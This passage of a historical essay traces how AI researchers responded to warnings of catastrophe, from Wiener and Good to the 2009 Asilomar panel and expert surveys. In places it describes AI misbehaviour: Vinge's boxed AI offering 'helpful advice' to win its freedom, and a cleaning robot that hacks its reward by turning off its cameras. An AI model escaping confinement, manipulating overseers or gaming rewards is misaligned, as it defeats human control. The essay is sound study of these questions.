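Researchers also get little credit for speculation. Most papers at AI conferences report technical progress, such as a better algorithm for an established problem, and Conitzer writes that researchers expect to be useful and win their peers' respect through this kind of work. In his introductory course, he moved on quickly from philosophical puzzles to programs that play games like Connect Four. At a workshop in Phoenix, the physicist Max Tegmark asked a panel that included Conitzer whether they would want an AI assistant to be conscious, and nobody answered. Conitzer suspected that the panellists knew the concepts but felt uncomfortable about how to approach them.

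Yudkowsky is less charitable, and thinks people mostly fear looking foolish. He cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Each person looked to the others, saw calm faces and stayed calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because they know nobody will think them silly. Yudkowsky predicted that there would never be such an alarm for AGI.

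How students behaved in a smoky room may not tell us much about how scientists judge a technology. A kinder explanation for researchers' silence is that long-range prediction is not their job. Someone who improves speech recognition has no special duty to hold a view about the year 2100. But if that is why researchers are silent, their silence is not evidence that the risk is small.

### Science fiction and religion

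Many researchers disliked the association between forecasts of superintelligence and science fiction. Conitzer described colleagues who wanted to reduce road deaths or improve healthcare and were tired of seeing a picture from *The Terminator* beside every other news article on AI. A year later, in *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality*, Conitzer (2017) asked whether talk that sounded like science fiction might discredit the wider effort to develop AI responsibly. He concluded that people worried about superintelligence should still be included in the discussion, partly because some of the most surprising recent results had come from people with very high hopes for AI.

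Brooks compared belief in the singularity, the point at which self-improving AI would advance beyond what humans can predict, to a religion. He said this belief offered eternal life to people who hoped to upload their minds to a computer, and that one of its prophets had set a date, 2029. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, quotes a critic who likewise thought the worry about AI was "really about religion".

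The resemblance may explain why researchers avoided the subject, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Dafoe and Russell point out that Turing, Good and Minsky all raised the risk. They describe the danger as a machine that pursues a badly specified objective more intelligently than the people who specified it, and note that such a machine doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone. Brooks replied to such scenarios that a program clever enough to subvert society would understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, answers that it might understand this and carry on, because its objective didn't include avoiding those problems. Russell's answer holds for a machine that pursues a fixed objective, but advanced AI may or may not be that kind of machine.

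Brooks had a better argument about films, which he said usually change one thing and leave the rest of the world alone. In *Blade Runner*, for example, the detective calls an almost human robot from a coin-operated payphone. Brooks argued that people would encounter annoying machines long before murderous ones, and would adapt along the way. He was right that lesser troubles would come first, but they help only if people learn the right lesson from them in time. In a 2026 paper, Conitzer wrote that he had seen several new kinds of safety failure in leading AI models over the previous two years, and that he was not sure anyone had clearly anticipated them.

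### Present harms, money and regulation

Some researchers fear that talk of extinction draws attention from harm that AI is already doing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI poses many real risks but thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. The journalist Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives get very rich.

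Money is the clearest case of a conflict. During the Phoenix conference, someone at a meeting of another scientific society called for spending 10% of the AI research budget on studying AI's effects on society. Funding was already tight, and Conitzer thought such proposals would not improve researchers' opinion of the people warning about AI. Researchers also worried about regulation. Brooks praised Etzioni for proposing rules on how people use AI, and contrasted this with "chicken little" calls to regulate research itself.

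Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another is less clear. A newspaper reader who becomes alarmed about superintelligence may care less about biased software, or may start to care about both. Even if talk of extinction does distract people from other problems, that is a reason to discuss it less but isn't evidence that extinction is unlikely.

Etzioni similarly complained that gloomy predictions ignore benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell replied that nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. The nuclear industry also shows that accidents can destroy the benefits. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster.

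### From "no date" to "no danger"

A researcher who refuses to give a date for AGI has not said that the risk is small. Getting from "I don't know when" to "not for a long time" takes an argument, and getting from there to "we needn't worry now" takes another. Several well-known sceptics have taken at least one of these steps without giving the argument for it.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most famous example in a 2015 interview, reprinted as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Asked about sentient AI in forty years, he said only that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated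 worse than people. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, added "I don't know", and concluded that this was too far away to work on productively. The following year, according to Fortune (2016), he said he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one, which is a choice about his own time and requires no forecast.

Russell replies that the right time to start depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI, while nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He compares this work on AI to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

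The asteroid comparison also has a weakness. Engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect, but in 2015 nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work, so research on the wrong design might have been wasted. This was Ng's best point, but it is about which research is useful, and it would hold even if the risk were large.

Etzioni drew the same inference from survey data. In 2016 he asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell point out that he never asked whether AI was a threat. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" himself, and he was among the most prominent people warning of the threat. Respondents could also have chosen that option while quite unsure, for example if they saw a 40% chance of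 superintelligence within 25 years. In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump but maintained that scientists should judge the risk from data.

Brooks makes a similar jump in his essay. He believed that AGI was possible in principle, and most of the seven errors he describes concern how fast it will come. Yet he listed AI that "might try to destroy us" among "things that are not going to happen". Readers can also make the opposite jump. Yudkowsky's stories about Wright and Fermi may leave them feeling that AGI must be close, although he states plainly that he is not claiming this.

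### Self-interest

Some critics suspect that the stated reasons are not the real ones. *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, by the risk researcher Seth Baum (2018), distinguishes doubt that aims to understand a question from doubt expressed for other purposes. His main example is the tobacco industry, which encouraged doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. AI companies might one day do the same, and academics might play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. The people who know AI best are also the ones building it, which Baum compares to having tobacco growers' own crop scientists study cancer.

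He found only hints that this was happening. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and much of the debate was civil and took place in academic journals. He also expected the academic motive to weaken during a boom, when AI researchers had no trouble finding jobs, though people who remembered earlier busts might still feel it. Russell suspected tribalism instead. A group of AI researchers had written in a report, without giving evidence, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, and he found it odd to defend AI by saying that it would never succeed.

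A motive can be a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. People who warn of disaster may have motives too. Baum foresaw that companies might voice concern in order to look responsible and escape regulation, and critics now often make a version of this charge. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball adds that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. If so, this also applies to industry sceptics such as Ng.

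Conitzer agrees that people should be suspicious of companies' claims about their own technology, especially when the companies are about to sell shares. But he doubts that any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product could do. Many of the employees who give warnings seem sincere to him. Warnings of danger also make a product sound powerful, so the charge that executives use them as marketing has some basis. That charge is harder to apply to someone who resigns over the danger, or to an academic with nothing to sell.

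### The same authors since 2025

Ng now treats AI extinction as fiction, whereas in 2015 he mostly argued that the problem was too distant to work on. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he describes the warnings as a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation, as he had told a US Senate forum in 2023.

Brooks has not changed his view much either. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that the world is "not on the verge" of replacing scientists with AI programs or of eliminating coding as a job. He thinks breathless predictions are as old as the field, and the only change is that the wider public now hears them. AI has since begun to write research papers from scratch, which makes his claim about scientists look less safe, though being able to write papers doesn't mean AI has replaced scientists.

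Russell still sees a significant chance that AGI will cause human extinction, according to NDTV's *Significant Chance Of Causing Human Extinction*. Yudkowsky has become more definite than he was in 2017, and in 2025 he published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport reports Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence would destroy humanity through indifference, as builders destroy an ant heap to put up a skyscraper. Newport, a computer scientist, is unconvinced, and states flatly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI.

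Conitzer has changed the most. In 2017 he was "quite sceptical" that human-level AI would arrive soon, and in 2026 he wrote a paper about machines that might design their own successors. He reports that academics are still a little more cautious than others about the future, but that AI can already do so much that they need less speculation to discuss it. He does not say whether or when self-improvement will take off, but he argues that nobody understands the risks well enough to call it safe.

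## How the field handled talk of catastrophe from 1950 to 2016

### The first warnings

Warnings about AI are slightly older than the term "artificial intelligence". In a 1951 BBC radio talk, Alan Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought the species would feel greatly humbled. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his conclusion that this new danger "can give us anxiety". Turing did not think the danger was close, but he said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

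The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained how a disaster might happen. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such a machine finds strategies its designer did not foresee and works too fast for anyone to follow. People may understand what it did, but only long after it has finished. If they also can't interfere once it has started, Wiener wrote, they need to make sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

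Wiener gave several examples of what could go wrong. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival, if the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted. These warnings didn't depend on a forecast of when such machines would arrive. Friends of Wiener's expected master-level chess programs in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make any such prediction himself.

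I. J. Good is the third of the early figures whom later writers cite most, although he was hardly a pessimist. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Later in the paper, Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but he warned that this held only if the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. He had been blunter in a 1959 lecture at IBM, when he said that an explosion of machine intelligence might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

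### How researchers answered

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program Wiener discussed, replied to him in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces part of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

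Samuel was right that his program had no will of its own. But Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what the owner asked for. Wiener feared something very close to a "subsidiary intention" that nobody has checked. He caused some of the confusion by also citing the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take control of mankind. In the passage, Samuel is responding to Butler's idea of a machine with its own will.

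Samuel was harsher two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an older paper of Wiener's and wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". He also criticised Wiener for underestimating computers in 1952. Samuel could fairly say that computers had done much more good than harm by 1981, but he could infer little from that about machines far more capable than any that existed.

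The philosopher David Chalmers writes in *The Singularity* (2010) that Good's paper was "largely unappreciated at the time", despite Good's eminence. He adds that later discussion took place mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities, and suggests that its speculative flavour may have put academics off.

Some AI researchers did address the question. In September 1966, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's most central figures, wrote for a large audience that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs could really improve themselves. He left open "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines". Scientific American reprinted the passage in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

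These early reactions came before the AI winters, so the winters can't explain them. Samuel replied to Wiener in 1960, when the field was near the height of its optimism and Herbert Simon was predicting machines that could do any work a man can do. Researchers in those years made long-range forecasts freely but seldom discussed what might go wrong if the forecasts came true. The later fear of looking foolish therefore reinforced an existing neglect.

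### Novelists, engineers and philosophers

After the 1960s, the people who continued to discuss catastrophe from AI mostly worked outside AI research. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

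Vinge thought that Good had failed to pursue the most disturbing consequences of his own idea, including human extinction. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using their results safely. Vinge thought confinement would fail. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, the captives could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He thought strict built-in rules would also fail, because they would make a machine less able and competition would favour people who built machines without them.

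Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who designed computers and did not work on AI, brought the worry to a much wider public. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes a 1998 meeting at which the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that intelligent robots, which Joy had always regarded as science fiction, were possible in the near term. Joy then read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to outcompete humans much as North American mammals had replaced most South American marsupials. When Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, about these ideas, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

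By then Yudkowsky was setting up the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Vinge, Joy and Bostrom had never been AI researchers, but two of the people who influenced the discussion had, so it is too simple to say that AI researchers expelled the subject. Moravec led robotics research at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Solomonoff, an AI pioneer, published an early argument for runaway progress in 1985. Chalmers also lists academic exceptions, such as the symposia on superintelligent machines that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000.

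### What the move outside changed

Talk of catastrophe took on a new vocabulary, which someone who had spent a career on planning algorithms would not have found in the field's journals. Vinge popularised "the Singularity", a word associated with his fiction. Yudkowsky's institute worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be safe and good for people. It also published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), in which "foom" imitates the sound of something taking off very fast.

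The methods were different too. Much of the argument proceeded by thought experiment, as in Vinge's locked house, or by extending trends in hardware. Chalmers reports a calculation that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by its designers, and machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time is

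2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

after which speed would be infinite. The laws of physics rule this out, as Chalmers notes, but speeds could still rise far beyond today's before reaching a limit. Yudkowsky derived a date of 2021 from reasoning of this kind and later stopped endorsing it. An AI researcher could follow the arithmetic easily, but would have had no experiment to run on it.

Chalmers tried to put the argument into a form that academics could criticise. He divided it into three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as people, AI more intelligent than any person will soon follow, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only if no nuclear war, decision to stop or similar event intervenes. Sceptics then have to say which premise is false. Chalmers thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would exist before 2100, though he would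 have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

The people who worried about AI also built their own institutions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that has grown since the early 2000s and sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers left behind academia's burdens and perhaps some of its strengths. They could work for years on questions that no conference would have accepted, but they had fewer critics who knew how real AI systems behaved.

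People who warned about the risks of AI lost standing among AI researchers. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, later recalled the mood around 2009 in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that researchers found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This is good evidence that researchers linked the warnings with outsiders, but it doesn't establish whether that link or academic indifference came first. Indifference pushed the discussion toward unusual places, which then gave academics another reason to stay away.

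### The 2009 panel at Asilomar

Selman was well placed to know, having co-chaired the field's first official inquiry into its long-term future. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. The members discussed the subject by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in late February 2009. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Oren Etzioni, Andrew Ng and Tom Dietterich, whose later scepticism appears in the previous section. Nobody on the list came from Yudkowsky's institute or Bostrom's.

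The AAAI asked the panel to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect that computers would reach human-level abilities or surpass human intelligence. The interim report of August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), gave no dates or probabilities. It reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and also about a singularity and a large-scale loss of control.

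One of three subgroups dealt with these long-term concerns and recommended outreach to explain the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", share the reasons for scientists' overall comfort, and turn attention back to shorter-term challenges. But some panelists also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, and Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. Reassuring the public that an event is unlikely is odd when the event still needs a better definition. The panel may have had good reasons for its comfort, but the interim report does not give them.

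Horvitz and Selman attributed the radical views to futurists and science-fiction authors. They named Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov, but not Turing, Wiener, Good or Minsky. The panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so its members probably knew where the idea came from. The interim report does not mention that one of the founders of AI research had publicly doubted whether people could keep control.

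The other two subgroups studied more concrete problems. One looked at privacy, smooth handovers between automated systems and people, and machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainties. Its members foresaw malware that used AI to study its victims over a long period and then secretly act against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attacks, but wrote that it would be wise to do research before there was evidence of any. The remaining subgroup considered legal liability, weapons, and machines that appear to have emotions. The panel was therefore willing to prepare for harms that had not happened yet, as long as its members could see how existing methods might lead to them.

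The choice of Asilomar recalled a famous 1975 meeting there, at which biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman admired the biologists' sense of responsibility but rejected a closer comparison. The biologists had recently gained the power to modify genes and had paused some of their research. AI researchers, by contrast, openly called their progress somewhat disappointing, and that disappointment had become a reason for calm.

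Six panel members presented highlights of the study at IJCAI (2009), a large international AI conference, a few weeks before the interim report appeared. A book reprinted the report three years later as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), and its findings were still interim. A commentator in the same book thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would become involved over time, mostly for happy reasons.

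### Puerto Rico and the 2015 letter

Selman also wrote in his slides that, five years after the panel, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception was finally starting to work. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, received enormous attention, but according to Selman, researchers were responding at least as much to their own field's results.

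In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico between AI researchers from universities and companies and people who worried about superintelligence. The organisers kept journalists out. An open letter from the meeting called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Russell signed it, as did leaders of deep learning such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and thousands of others followed. The letter presented the 2009 panel as a forerunner. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for such research, some of which went to a centre led by Bostrom.

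The letter's central demand was close to Wiener's views in 1960, but the letter did not mention extinction, only avoiding "pitfalls". A separate list of research priorities covered both near-term subjects, such as law, employment and software security, and the control of much more capable systems. People who cared only about self-driving cars could therefore sign alongside people who feared the end of the world. The wording helped attract many respected signatories, but it also makes a signature very weak evidence of the signer's P(doom). Scientists signed much more explicit warnings from 2023 on.

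### Two documents of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016, went further in turning the worry into ordinary research. It is about accidents, or harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and most of its examples involve a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster if its instructions don't mention vases. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might turn off its cameras. It can't ask a person to check every small decision, so it has to learn from limited supervision. While trying new ways of mopping, it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

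Amodei and colleagues gave each problem a technical name, such as "reward hacking" for the robot that closes its eyes, and proposed experiments. They acknowledged the discussion of superintelligent machines with badly specified goals, but thought that work on accidents didn't require such extreme cases and that relying on them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. The robot example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but a graduate student could now build a small version of it, test a remedy within a few months, and might publish the result at a conference. The drawback was that a reader could accept the whole research programme without forming any view about catastrophe.

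That September, the first report of the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, based at Stanford, took a more sceptical line. Horvitz had started the project, which he traced to the 2009 panel, and his original list of subjects included the loss of control of AI systems. The report, however, was about life in a typical North American city in 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and education. Written by 17 people, it found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It also contained the unsupported remark, noted by Russell, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible.

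The word "imminent" makes the finding quite narrow. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could agree with it and still be very worried. The Stanford panel, which also included Rodney Brooks, shared five members with the 2009 panel, among them Etzioni and the Stanford chair, Peter Stone. The two panels' similar conclusions carry less weight because of this overlap.

### Did reluctance delay the research?

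These documents prove some effects of the reluctance but don't settle others. The 2009 panel was asked about timing but gave no dates, and it recommended reassurance without publishing its reasons. The people who brought the concern to mainstream researchers in 2015 and 2016 used language that didn't require anyone to talk about extinction, and Amodei and colleagues explained why they preferred it.

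A more serious charge is that researchers would have started work on safety years earlier if they had been less embarrassed by the subject. This is plausible, since a young researcher in 2009 who read that the leaders of the field saw a "low likelihood" of disaster had little reason to build a career on preventing one. But the documents can't prove it, because the state of the technology is also a good explanation for the delay. In 2009 few learning systems were capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways, and Selman put technical progress first when he explained the later change. Some of the work that Amodei and colleagues proposed would have been hard to do much sooner.

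In 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld published a paper at AAAI's conference that fits neither explanation well. It considered how to stop software agents from harming their users, for example by deleting files while trying to free disk space. They proposed telling an agent which conditions it must not disturb and which it must restore afterwards. The vase-breaking robot described by Amodei and colleagues poses much the same problem. So the field would accept a paper on AI safety when it was about existing software, and useful work did not have to wait for deep learning. Weld and Etzioni subtitled their paper "a call to arms", yet no large research programme followed for two decades. Fear of speculation can't easily explain that, because the paper wasn't speculative. Most researchers may have had other problems that seemed more urgent.

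### Etzioni's poll

By 2016 Etzioni was arguing that most experts did not share Bostrom's concern. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that in March the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%.

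| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

It helps that everyone answered the same question about a stated definition, and a response rate of 41% is respectable for busy people. But the question named Bostrom, whose talk in Phoenix had divided the same community only weeks earlier, and fellows who disliked his book may have been inclined to pick a later date. Nobody tested this by giving half of the fellows a version without his name. The third answer also covers everything from 2042 onward, so the results don't show whether a researcher expected superintelligence in thirty years or a thousand.

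Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. In their reply in MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he could as easily have added the middle two and written that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. "Inevitable" is a little strong, since respondents only said when they thought it would happen, but Dafoe and Russell's point about the headline is fair. The same answers show that most respondents expected superintelligence eventually and hardly any expected it soon.

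Neither sum measures how many fellows saw a threat. The 20 who answered "never" presumably saw none from superintelligence, though they might still have feared less capable systems. The 54 who answered "in more than 25 years" could have held almost any view of the threat. Dafoe and Russell compared them to people who expect the worst of climate change to be more than 25 years away, a belief nobody takes as a reason to ignore climate change. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), for example, two advocates of research on AI risk had already written that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted the research to begin anyway because they thought the research would take several decades.

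Dafoe and Russell's argument had weaknesses too. They wrote that, to their knowledge, none of the early figures who raised the risk, including Good, had ever called superintelligent AI imminent. But in 1962 Good had predicted an intelligence explosion for 1978, and in 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. Dafoe was also not a disinterested party, since he was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Dafoe and Russell's main objection doesn't depend on either point. They could also cite a survey by Müller and Bostrom that had asked researchers directly whether the effects of human-level AI would be good or bad.

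Etzioni's response was friendlier than his article. He agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work, which he called "a topic of major concern", but he stood by the poll.

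## Surveys that ask when AI will match people

Etzioni gave his respondents four answers to choose from. Other researchers have asked people to estimate years and probabilities, first in small polls and later in surveys of thousands of authors. Most claims about when "experts" expect human-level AI come from these surveys.

### The early polls

In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at the adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the answers from his graph: 0 for 5 years, 1 for 10, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. The paper gives these as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably head counts. If so, the median respondent expected human-level AI by about 2022, and only the 25 who answered "more than 50 years"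 can still be right. Michie also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

The results of later conference polls depended heavily on who attended. In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 answered "more than 50 years" and 50 answered "never". Three years later, Seth Baum and two colleagues got 21 people to fill in a paper questionnaire at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Their dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation,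 and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Baum and his colleagues concluded that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI in the relatively near term.

The questions differed, but AI had changed too little in three years to explain such a contrast in the answers. Who was surveyed probably explains some of it, since people who think general AI is impossible seldom attend a conference about building it.

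Müller and Bostrom tried to get round this problem by polling four groups in 2012 and 2013. The response rate was 49% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, 65% among attendees of two conferences on AGI, 29% among the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 10% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the first two groups knew who was asking.

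Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year for 50% was 2040 overall, but 2050 for both the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the most-cited AI authors. People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 responses, and their median was also 2040. The overall mean for 50% was 2081, because the form accepted years up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised it. Both the median and the mean exclude respondents who answered "never", who made up 4% at the 50% level and 16.5% at the 90% level.

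Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to "extremely bad", which the form explained as existential catastrophe. Respondents from the AGI conferences gave it 24%, and the most-cited authors gave it 8%. The AGI group also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome than the most-cited authors did, so they seem to have expected AI to have larger effects, whether good or bad. The overall figure of 18% therefore depends heavily on how many people from each group answered.

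### Surveying the authors

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) avoids most of this by inviting people based on their publications. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people answered. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked authors from the same two conferences when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and published the forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Grace's team repeated ESPAI in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, when they added four publication venues.

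| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | What machines must do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | not known | Match adult human intelligence | about 2022 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | not known | Pass the Turing test | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
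| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although those years included AlphaGo's later successes and the first large language models. It then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new venues don't explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI dates of 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences differed by about three months from those of respondents who had not.

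Grace's team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who took part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, they offered $50 to half of the recipients and nothing to the rest, and after far more of the paid group answered, they offered the money to everyone. They also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who did not, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. People from Asia were also somewhat less likely to answer. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

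Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so the survey did not mainly attract enthusiasts for the subject. The forecasts still call for some caution, because most came from people who had given the question limited thought and who spent about a quarter of an hour on the whole questionnaire.

### How answers become a date

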